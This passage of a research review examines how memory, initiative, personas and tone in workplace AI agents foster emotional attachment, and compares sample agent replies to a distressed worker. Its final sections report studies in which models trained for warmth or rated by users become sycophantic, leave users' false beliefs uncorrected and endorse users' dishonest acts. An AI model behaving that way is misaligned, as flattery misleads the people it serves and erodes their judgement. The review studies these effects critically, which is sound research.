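Switching memory off would therefore probably not stop people from growing close to an agent they talk to about their lives, though five days may be too short for memory to show its full effect. It would also make the agent less useful, because a worker would have to explain the same project every morning. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a support agent that kept context between sessions, shows some of the benefit of familiarity. Users' opening messages shrank by about 3.4% a day, or more than a third over the two weeks, while their ratings of the agent's helpfulness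 rose slightly. This is only indirect evidence of what an office would lose without memory, because the study attributes the shorter messages mainly to users learning how the agent responded, and credits memory with making the support more personal.

A more promising option is to store work facts separately from personal disclosures and carry only the work facts into later sessions. The agent would remember a client's preferred report format, for example, but not the user's divorce. Shi and colleagues similarly call for a cap on memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations.

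Some sentences belong in both categories. If a worker types that she can't do Thursdays because she has chemotherapy, the agent needs to remember her availability but not the reason for it. Software that sorts these details automatically will sometimes keep the wrong one, or delete an accessibility need that the worker then has to disclose again. Letting workers see and edit what the agent has saved would catch some of these errors. None of these studies tested separate stores, so any effect the stores have on attachment is a guess. The privacy benefit is easier to defend, as long as the employer doesn't also log the full conversation.

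### Who starts the conversation

*The New Social Image* (2026), a paper about AI at work, distinguishes reactive assistants, which wait for a request, from proactive ones, which take steps without being asked, and autonomous ones, which make decisions and act without confirmation. Initiative could encourage attachment because, between people, an unprompted "how did it go?" is a sign that someone has been thinking about you, whereas an agent can send the same question on a timer.

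There is little evidence that proactive agents turn task use into emotional reliance. *The New Social Image* reviews some research in which people preferred proactive personas, finding them more energetic and upbeat. Other people thought a highly proactive robot intruded on their decisions. A preference for an upbeat assistant doesn't show attachment to it. In the study by Sumida and colleagues, every student's agent opened with a reminder of earlier conversations, so the study can't show what difference the opening made.

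An agent that never starts a conversation is also less useful, because it can't warn anyone when, say, a payroll run fails. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), a proactive assistant for daily life, 75% of participants said its help was not intrusive and the rest were neutral. Participants valued information they could act on more than generic questions and broad suggestions. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may have improved their ratings. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), however, argues that unsolicited help at work can threaten employees' sense of themselves, since doing a job well and independently is part of many people's identity.

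Both support much the same rule, that an agent should start a conversation only when it has something specific for the worker to act on. It could tell her that the 2 a.m. backup failed, but not that she seemed stressed yesterday. This restriction seems to lose little of value, because most of the initiative that people found useful doesn't imitate friendship.

### Constant availability

Availability matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, people most want to talk at times when friends and partners are often unreachable: late at night, during working hours, or just after an argument. During working hours, an agent is already open on the worker's screen.

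No trial cited here tested limiting an agent's hours. The closest evidence is about repeated contact. Closeness in the DeepMind study grew mainly with repeated conversations, and Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found that few are needed. They asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their impressions of the two had begun to converge. A worker who has a companion chatbot at home might bring her habits to the office agent, however plainly the employer has designed it.

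Shutting the agent off at six o'clock would be a crude remedy. It would lock out night shifts and people in other time zones, and it would stop the agent from working overnight, which is one of the main attractions of agents. It also wouldn't stop someone from venting to the agent about an argument at three in the afternoon. And someone who wants to vent at midnight may have a companion chatbot on her phone and simply use that instead.

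The results for non-personal talk suggest limiting long personal conversations rather than hours. An agent could run tasks all night but end these conversations sooner, or at least do nothing to prolong them. Some workers would lose a harmless comfort they valued. Whether that is worth it depends on how many others the limit would protect, and there are no figures for this.

### Sending people to colleagues

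A good conversation with AI may make people more likely to choose AI again, but the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that a good conversation with a person has the opposite effect. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

Most of the gap came from the human conversations, although Shi and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning about AI. They also report which partner people wanted at the start. Among those assigned to the chatbot, about 68% had initially wanted AI, and that share changed by only two or three points after the conversation. Among those assigned to a person, about 62% had wanted AI, and the share fell by nearly 17 points. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since so many people already wanted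 AI, but the result is still quite encouraging for anyone hoping to steer workers back to each other.

The human listeners won people over, although participants who had asked for a person got less emotional support than they expected. These participants found the listeners much less judgmental than they had feared.

People have more reason to fear judgment from a colleague than from an anonymous stranger, though, because the colleague will be at Monday's meeting. In Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, one person did not want to "burden" loved ones, and another did not want to be "the friend who's always complaining." An agent that suggested a colleague to confide in could make a worker with similar worries feel exposed, and one that contacted the colleague directly would betray her trust.

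Practical questions are a safer place to start referring workers to colleagues. When a worker asks how to claim for a cancelled train, the agent could answer and add that Priya in finance handles exceptions. The worker would still get her answer immediately, and this would bring back some of the small exchanges that colleagues lose when everyone asks AI first.

Withholding the answer until she had asked Priya would create more contact, but it would also waste everyone's time and probably make Priya resent the agent. Even the gentle version would burden a few experts, because their names would appear in many answers. An employer could spread the load by naming several people or asking experts to opt in. None of this has been tested at work. In the experiments, people spent five minutes with an attentive stranger who had been told to be supportive, and talking to a busy finance officer may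 do less to make people want human company.

### When the agent is replaced

Employers often change software, so a worwho relies on an agent for comfort can lose it overnight. The evidence on how people react comes from consumers. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor.

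Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers classified the language of the posts and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post about chatbots on Reddit are likely to be heavy users. Some of the negative posts were probably ordinary complaints. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, one user objected only that GPT-5 "struggles with reasoning".

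OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning, and ChatGPT users reacted more mildly. The whole difference could be because Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT does not, so the notice may not have helped.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces GPT-4o through to its retirement. OpenAI made it the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept it as the default for 451 days. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it in August 2025. The head of ChatGPT later confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

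Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. Users defended the value they had built up with GPT-4o, and many doubted that its successors were adequate replacements. Wu concludes that users do not necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one. Like the posts that Lai studied, these came from protesters, so they do not show how many users agreed.

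Three measures for workplace agents follow fairly directly from this, although nobody has tested them as remedies for attachment. The simplest is to give workers notice before an agent is changed or replaced. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to a new model, and at work that is often the more serious problem. An accountant who uses the agent to close the books should have at least one month-end to use the old and new versions side by side, and two weeks' notice would not guarantee that. Notice also gives an attached worker time to adjust and to object. An employer should promise it only for routine changes, because an agent that leaks customer data must be withdrawn immediately.

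Continuity of function means that the replacement can do the same work on the first day. The employer would move saved templates, permissions and project facts to the new agent and test it on the tasks staff do. This mainly addresses functional dependence. It would not console someone like the user Lai quotes, who called the chatbot's persona Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Copying the old agent's manner might console that user for a while, but it would also preserve the bond that made the replacement hard. It also might not work. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, as its title indicates, disputes that a loss of empathy was the reason.

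Plain versioning means telling workers which model they are using, when it will change, and what will be different, in the tone of any other software update. It rules out farewell messages and silent switches in the middle of a conversation. Workers would not have to guess whether the agent had changed or they had done something wrong. But a version label does not prevent attachment. GPT-4o had a plain name, and its users still grew attached to it and made it a hashtag.

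Separate storage would help most when an agent is replaced. If the project facts are stored outside the model, the employer can transfer them to the next one, and a worker who once mentioned her divorce does not have to wonder whether the new agent knows about it.

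## Which human-like features create attachment?

Designers can use four main kinds of anthropomorphic cue: identity, spoken voice, wording and personality. Identity cues include a name, a gender, a face or a job title. Wording cues include saying "I", claiming to have feelings, and claiming experiences that software can't have had. Personality is a manner, such as warmth or sarcasm, that stays consistent across replies.

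Researchers test whether human-like features make people see software as human-like, enjoy it or trust it. They test much less often whether people become attached to it. A feature can affect these outcomes differently, so an employer who learns that staff like a named agent still knows little about whether they are attached to it.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment on attachment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern of activity inside the language model Llama-3.1-70B that goes with relationship-seeking replies, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. Adding it made the model joke, express emotion, claim lived experience and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They could set the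 strength from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

One study randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that ranged from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the relationship-avoiding ones. They also felt better understood (10 points), relied on the model more (2.7 points) and were more comfortable telling it personal things (2.5 points), but they did not find it more helpful.

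In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. A company that tries out a relationship-seeking agent for an afternoon would therefore overestimate how much staff will enjoy it and would probably miss the attachment.

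Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of relationship-seeking and then fell, apparently because the most effusive versions put people off. A little warmth may therefore not be a safe compromise. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of 0.28, so ordinary assistants already lean towards relationship-seeking before an employer adds a name or a face.

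These effects are modest, and the reliance score covers both wanting to discuss problems with the AI and using information it gave, which may be functional dependence. The friendlier AI also differed in many cues at once, so it is unclear whether the jokes, the claimed feelings or the interest in the user had the largest effect. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the friendlier manner did.

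### Seeming human is not the same as being trusted

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics. They varied two sets of cues. For the first, they gave the chatbot a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies of varying speed and length. For the second, they made it warm, had it ask social follow-up questions, and told it to match the user's style.

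People rated the chatbot about 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale when it had both bundles than when it had neither. Each bundle alone added about 0.2 points. People also engaged more with the most human-like version (d = 0.25, or a quarter of the typical spread between people). But in a game with a payoff at stake, participants who had 100 points to divide entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002). The researchers attribute this to people finding the chatbot more human but no more competent.

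Some results differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a name and an informal tone but no added warmth made people less likely to do either. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers treat these results as exploratory. They are a reason for a multinational employer to test a persona in more than one office, but they are too imprecise to justify designing a different one for each.

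In an earlier experiment by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries explained in their own words what had made a chatbot seem human or not. They mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their perspective (24%) and the speed of its replies (23%). Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth, and equally few mentioned consciousness. Removing a fluent agent's name and picture would leave in place most of the features these people noticed.

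In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also found that people judge how human a chatbot seems and how reliable it is largely by different things. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini. Half of them used versions that differed in warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, they trusted the most competent version 2.3 points more than the least competent one, with no clear difference in how human the two seemed. They rated the warmest version 1.3 points more human than the least warm one and trusted it 0.6 points more.

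That small gain in trust conflicts with the result of the trust game. Kadambi and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, and stated trust is easier to influence than the number of points people will risk. Each of their participants also tried every combination, so a cold version may have seemed worse next to a friendly one.

The other half talked to chatbots with different kinds of empathy. People trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood what they were going through. When it appeared to share their feelings, it seemed more human but gained no trust. This suits a workplace agent, which can acknowledge that a deadline has moved forward two days without claiming to be anxious about it too. But people gave these ratings after every two exchanges, so the experiment can't show how either kind of empathy affects attachment over months.

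### One cue at a time

Few experiments change only one cue at a time. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Araujo compared a chatbot called Jamie, which wrote informally, with one that had a machine-like name and wrote formally. People felt a stronger sense of social presence with Jamie, and this was associated with a stronger emotional connection to the company behind the chatbot. Because the name and the writing style changed together, the informal language alone could account for these results.

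The evidence on faces is also unclear. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 US adults chat for ten minutes with a chatbot that had no picture, a picture they chose from a gallery, or one they created by describing it. People who created the picture reported more rapport than people who chose one (3.96 against 3.53 on a five-point scale), but neither group differed reliably from people who had no picture. The gallery contained only cartoon-like animals, so the experiment provides little evidence about human faces.

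| Cue | What it is for | What experiments found | Plainer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, gender, job title | Makes the agent easy to refer to and indicates its role | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues: a name combined with an informal style made a chatbot seem slightly more human | A label for the task, such as "invoice agent" |
| Face | Makes the agent easy to spot on a screen | Brandt and Wang: no clear gain in rapport over having no picture | An icon or the company's logo |
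| Voice | Frees the hands and helps people who can't easily read or type | The 28-day trial with OpenAI found no significant effect on emotional dependence | Text by default, with a clear, calm voice as an option |
| Saying "I" | Keeps sentences short and natural | Some evidence on trust, little on attachment | "I" for actions, never for feelings |
| Claims of feeling or shared experience | Expresses sympathy and builds rapport | Kadambi and colleagues: apparent shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy | A plain statement of the user's situation |
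| Personality | Makes the agent pleasant and predictable | Kirk and colleagues: a relationship-seeking manner raised attachment but not helpfulness | A polite, brief and steady tone |

A plainer voice has drawbacks. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a review of 106 papers, cites research in which voice agents with an androgynous voice were less usable and less liked than those with gendered voices. It also cites a survey which found that human-like voices increase engagement but can reproduce stereotypes. An employer could avoid the stereotype of the helpful female assistant by offering several voices, but nobody seems to have tested how this affects attachment.

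Designers can drop the common practice of matching the user's style, with no apparent downside. Brandt and Wang also tested chatbots that quietly did this. People were less satisfied with them and found them less human-like than chatbots that kept a steady style, perhaps because the shifts made the chatbot seem inconsistent.

### What the agent says about itself

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wording in 395 examples of output that people had described as human-like or harmful into 19 types. A workplace agent could easily do without many of them. For example, Replika declared its love for a user, Google's Bard claimed to have enjoyed incense much more after trying a higher-quality kind, and Meta's AI claimed to have bought an air conditioner that it never used. An office agent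 that says it has been through some hard quarters itself is making a milder claim to human experience.

Phrases such as "I don't know" and "maybe" suggest a mind that can judge its own limits, but they also warn people that an answer may be wrong. That warning is worth keeping even if it makes the agent seem a little more human. Often the agent can just give the reason for the doubt, for example that a scan is blurred and the total could be 380 or 880.

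DeVrio and colleagues' taxonomy lists wording that might make software seem human. They deliberately interpreted "human-like" broadly, and they did not test how readers reacted to each type of wording or whether anyone became attached.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a catalogue of ways to make AI output plainer, cites an experiment in which an AI's use of "I" increased trust in some contexts. According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), human-like cues such as this can also backfire, because people expect more of software that seems human and get angrier when it fails.

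The wording of product descriptions seems to matter less. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked people to choose between human-like and plain descriptions of products. When the human-like version said the software thinks or knows, people picked it as the one they would personally trust in 56.5% of 642 choices. Wording that suggested agency, or compared the software to a living thing, made no reliable difference.

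### Agents in the group chat

Borges and Gill argue that research on these cues has concentrated on what appears inside the chat window and neglected the agent's place in people's lives. Borges built a personal agent called Liv, which runs on Claude, gave it a phone number, and added it to his contacts and to nine group chats with his friends. He and Gill list six features that they say turn a tool into an "entity": a name, an image, a place among the user's contacts, a personality modelled on a particular person, membership of shared chats, and lasting memory. An office agent can gain several of these almost by accident if the IT department gives it an account in the company's chat software and an entry in the staff directory. Some companies go further and list agents as employees.

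In one chat, a friend asked Liv why it had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill believe she was hurt, though she could have been joking.

Borges and Gill's evidence is two months of Borges's own experience, exported chats, and written answers from 12 of the 15 to 20 people who met Liv. Borges coded all of this material himself. He also gave Liv all six features and had no comparison agent that lacked any of them, so the study can't show which features mattered. Borges and Gill call it a preliminary evaluation and propose controlled experiments.

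They also claim that people don't respond this way to the same model when they use it through a generic web interface. The #keep4o protest, which they cite, seems to contradict this, since those users grew attached to GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT. A phone number and a place in the group chat may well strengthen attachment, but people can become attached without them.

The paper's point about consent is stronger. Someone who accepts an agent in a group chat has not necessarily agreed to let it store everything she posts there. The same problem arises in a team channel at work, where a worker may find it harder to object if her manager added the agent.

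### Loneliness and seeing the AI as human

Perhaps attachment depends less on an AI's design than on how human each user believes it to be. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for users of AI companions. Only 24 used the AI mainly for study, work or looking things up.

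People who saw their AI as more human-like scored higher on a scale of problematic dependence, which covered failed attempts to cut down, anxiety without the AI, and putting it ahead of real people. The link held after adjusting for how well the AI met each person's psychological needs, such as feeling accepted, with each additional standard deviation of perceived human-likeness associated with dependence scores 0.39 standard deviations higher on average.

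This was a cross-sectional survey, so the researchers questioned everyone once. This kind of survey can show how closely two things are associated, but not which came first. If seeing an AI as human makes people dependent on it, the two should usually go together, so finding no association would have counted against the theory. The survey did find one, but people who have come to need a chatbot may start to see it as more human, or something else, such as a painful divorce, may lead to both.

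The two sets of questions also overlap. The human-likeness scale included a question about whether the AI seemed to truly care about the user, and the dependence scale included one about whether it really understood the user as a person. Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, so the link between human-likeness and dependence may look stronger than it is.

The result for loneliness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Lonelier people were not noticeably more dependent once the researchers adjusted for the other factors. Loneliness did slightly strengthen the link between having needs met by the AI and depending on it, but among the 583 people who used one of five named companion apps, this effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. These results would be a poor basis for singling out lonely employees.

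*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika or to do something without AI. Such a trial can show how using Replika affects people, but it can't settle how seeing Replika as human affects them, because the researchers couldn't assign how human each person found it. Experiments that change the agent itself are a better guide for design decisions.

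### What tech workers worry about

Some of the people who decide how human an AI agent seems have thought about the risks, but not much about emotional dependence. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 US tech workers in October and November 2023. The workers raised six hazards: extra work to manage the AI, misplaced trust, convincing fakes, worse experiences for users and weaker human contact, uneven understanding of AI, and losing their jobs to it. Emotional dependence was not listed separately, and the closest concern was one product manager's fear that the next generation would confuse dealing with AI and dealing with people, and end up solitary.

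Many of the workers had no guidelines, and they meant different things by "human-like". Some meant natural conversation and others meant skilled work, while one content manager thought ChatGPT's comma mistakes made it seem more human. An engineer doubted that anyone could define humanity well enough to write guidelines about it. Design teams therefore need specific instructions, such as "remove the name and the claims to have feelings", because "make the agent less human-like" is too vague to follow.

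Focus groups can reveal a range of worries but not how common they are. These workers also tended to notice the hazards closest to their own jobs. The three policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud. Only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models. The discussions were mostly about the chatbots of 2023, not agents that can send messages and change files.

### The case for some human-likeness

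The most obvious benefit is ease of use. Several of the tech workers liked being able to type a question as they would say it, without hunting for keywords. Software can offer this by understanding ordinary language, without having a name or feelings. One designer in the focus groups said her company's research had found little appetite for human-like output, as opposed to human-like input. But fluency does make an agent seem human, and no employer would want to remove it, so any usable agent may create some attachment.

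Human-likeness may also encourage people to adopt the agent. Borges and Gill cite a meta-analysis of 108 samples and 11,053 people that found anthropomorphism moderately increased people's intention to use robots and similar agents. It did so more by making the agents seem intelligent, useful and easy to use than by building rapport. An employer can probably get much of this benefit by making the agent good at its job. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, competence raised perceived usefulness by 3 points on a 7-point scale, while warmth raised it by about half a point. Still, some people prefer a friendlier agent. In the ten-country experiment, 76% wanted future AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used.

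Speech is the human-like feature with the strongest accessibility argument. A worker who can't see the screen or use a keyboard may need a voice, and an unpleasant or unclear one would burden her far more than her colleagues. Accessibility doesn't require the voice to express emotion, such as by sighing or saying that it missed her.

Human-likeness is most clearly justified in training simulations. A new manager practising how to dismiss someone needs a simulated employee who gets upset, not a polite, neutral agent. Zhu and colleagues cite work on agents for autistic teenagers practising social skills, where users wanted a high degree of realism. For productivity tools, they cite users who considered a human-like appearance unnecessary. A simulated character can also disappear when the exercise ends, and the agent can then give feedback in its usual plain manner.

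Letting workers choose how human an agent seems may itself strengthen their attachment to it. In the exploratory study *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality during a conversation. Participants valued the control, but they also reported seeing the chatbot as more human-like and trusting it more. Similarly, Brandt and Wang found that people felt more rapport with a chatbot when they had created its picture than when they had only picked one. A setting for the length or formality of replies would give workers some control without asking them to invent a character.

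### One introduction, rewritten

Suppose a company introduces an agent to a new employee in its accounts department like this:

> Hi Dana! I'm Mia, your new teammate in Accounts 😊 I'm so excited to get to know you! I've survived a few brutal month-ends myself, so I know how stressful they get. I'm here for you day or night, whether you need an invoice chased or just someone to talk to. How are you feeling today?

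A plainer version might be:

> This is the invoice agent, an AI system that Accounts uses. I match invoices to orders, flag duplicates and draft reminders to suppliers. I don't send anything until you approve it. I can misread scanned invoices, so you should check the totals. Accounts keeps a record of this chat. If a supplier disputes a payment, you can ask Priya Shah. Which invoice do you want to start with?

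Nobody has tested this pair. A plain introduction won't achieve much if the replies that follow are gushing. Each change has a reason, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

"The invoice agent" replaces "Mia" and "teammate" because it describes the software's job to Dana without giving it a gender or a place on the team. The rest of that sentence makes clear that the software is an AI system and who runs it. *Dehumanizing Machines* cites research that recommends disclosing much the same facts.

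A list of tasks replaces the emoji and the excitement. This should help Dana judge whether the agent is useful, and in the student experiment, competence increased trust far more than warmth did.

The claim about month-ends is false because the software has never been through one. The plain version instead mentions a real weakness, the misread scans, so Dana knows what to check.

The agent may still run all night, but it no longer gives this as a reason to confide in it. It also drops the phrase "someone to talk to" and instead gives Dana the name of a colleague who can help with disputes and warns her that Accounts keeps what she types.

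The agent now closes by asking Dana about an invoice instead of her feelings. This may be the most important change, because in the four-week trial, emotional conversation raised reliance more than a friendly manner did. Dana can still bring up a bad day herself.

The agent still refers to itself as "I". This may make it seem slightly more human, but "I don't send anything until you approve it" is short and shows exactly who does what. "Nothing is sent without approval" would leave Dana wondering whose approval is needed.

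## How should an agent reply when a worker confides in it?

Suppose Ruth buys laboratory supplies for a university, using a procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts orders. Her colleague Tom rejects her plan to change suppliers in front of the whole team. Afterward, she types to the agent, "Tom made me look stupid in there. You're the only one in this office who understands me."

She may be half joking, or she may be nearly as dependent as the man who could not face his inbox alone. The agent can't tell from one message, so its reply has to suit both cases.

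### Three replies to Ruth

An affectionate reply might be:

> That means so much to me, Ruth. I do understand you, and I can see how hard you work even if they can't. Tom was completely out of line. I'm always here when you need me.

In the first sentence, the agent claims a feeling, which gives Ruth a reason to care for it in return. In the second, it agrees that it understands her and ranks itself above her colleagues, so she has less reason to turn to them. In the third, it takes her side based only on her account. In the last, it offers to be constantly available, which no colleague can match. This is roughly the relationship-seeking manner that raised attachment but not helpfulness in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

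A cold reply might be:

> I am an AI system. I cannot discuss personal matters. Do you want to approve the Hartley order?

Ruth already knew the first sentence. The second implies that she was wrong to mention her afternoon, and doesn't suggest anywhere else she could talk about it. The third is useful, but right after the second it sounds like a dismissal. The reply doesn't encourage attachment, but it may leave Ruth feeling more alone, or lead her to turn to a companion chatbot after her next bad day. A cold reply may not even stop her confiding in the agent. Across all the versions that Kirk and colleagues tested, including the relationship-avoiding ones, people's comfort with telling the model personal things averaged 68 out of 100, well above the other measures of attachment.

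A kind but bounded reply might be:

> Being turned down in front of the team sounds humiliating. I'm software and I only have your side of it, so I can't tell you what Tom was thinking. Is there anyone you'd like to talk it over with, here or at home? If you want to go back to Tom, I can help you set out the case for the new supplier.

In the first sentence, the agent acknowledges what happened without claiming to share the feeling or agreeing that Tom was wrong. In the second, it corrects Ruth's idea of the agent once and gives a practical reason for not judging Tom. In the third, it points her towards people but leaves the choice to her. In the last, it offers help that might mend things with Tom.

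The reply also doesn't ask Ruth to say more. In the same trial, talking about emotional topics increased people's reliance and made them 6.7 points more comfortable disclosing personal information, and the effects grew over time. If Ruth wants to go on, the agent can answer her kindly without asking questions that keep the conversation going.

Nobody has tested these three replies on workers, and "I'm software" may annoy some workers. The evidence for the bounded reply comes from experiments on its individual parts.

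### How developers and employers set the tone

A developer shapes much of a language model's manner by training it on human ratings. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each reply. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. Raters mostly prefer accurate, useful answers, but they also like people to agree with them, and the reward model learns both preferences.

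Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55% of raters choose the affectionate reply to Ruth over the bounded one. Under the usual formula for converting such choices into reward scores, the two replies' scores differ by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Developers also penalise the model for drifting from how it wrote before. If the weight on that penalty is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the affectionate reply by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that was equally likely to write either reply before training would then write the affectionate one about 88% of the time.

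*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this kind of training, describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming that users are right makes a model seem more helpful. It cites an experiment in which models did far worse at simple arithmetic after a user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446. Ratings from ordinary users can also encourage sycophancy, since Claude's users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations that risked undermining their own judgement.

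A developer or vendor can also use targeted fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand bounded replies to workers who confide in an agent.

An employer that buys a finished agent can often change only its standing instructions, the text the model receives before each conversation. These are quick to write and easy to reverse. An instruction such as "Be warm and supportive" could easily produce the affectionate reply, so it would be safer to describe specific behaviour by telling the agent to acknowledge a personal problem briefly, not to claim feelings or judge people who aren't there, and to offer practical help.

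### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier tone changes only how an answer sounds, as employers might assume. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy, validation and informal language while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

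The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst conditions.) When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when they added a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

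Ruth's message expresses both closeness and distress. Closeness made no clear difference in the experiment, so her distress is the greater risk to the agent's accuracy. If she adds that she thinks she has 30 days to cancel the Hartley order, but the contract allows only 14, a warm agent would be more likely to leave her mistake uncorrected.

The extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Standing instructions to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning, but they still raised one model's error rate by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

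Standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly failed to detect the problem. Only the smallest model scored noticeably lower on either, so an employer who reran a vendor's benchmarks after making an agent friendlier could conclude that nothing had changed.

No people used the models in this study, and workers rarely attach a sad remark to a trivia question. The models date from 2024, and developers may now have more careful ways of making a model friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. The bounded reply to Ruth is also meant to be both warm and honest.

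### Flattery and the wish to come back

Ruth can check a cancellation date against the contract, but she can't look up whether Tom was out of line. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreement on the second kind of question, where a model endorses what the user has done, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

A test of 11 models on 11,587 questions and statements found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that every one of these posters was. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Another set described harmful or dishonest acts, including a few that could happen in any office, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.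 When the models took a clear position on acts in this set, they endorsed them 47% of the time.

The researchers then asked 800 US adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing version felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

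This was an intention to return after one conversation, which is well short of emotional dependence, although the paper's title uses the word "dependence". The comparison may also overstate the appeal of flattery, because some people may have disliked being scolded by the disapproving version. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers had instructed that version to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

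The experiment had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Ruth might also think the agent agreed with her if it ignored her remark about Tom. That is a reason for the agent to say outright, in the bounded reply, that it has heard only her side.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 804 people a written conflict and an AI's verdict on it, varying both the tone and the content of the verdict. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the AI agreed with them made a large difference.

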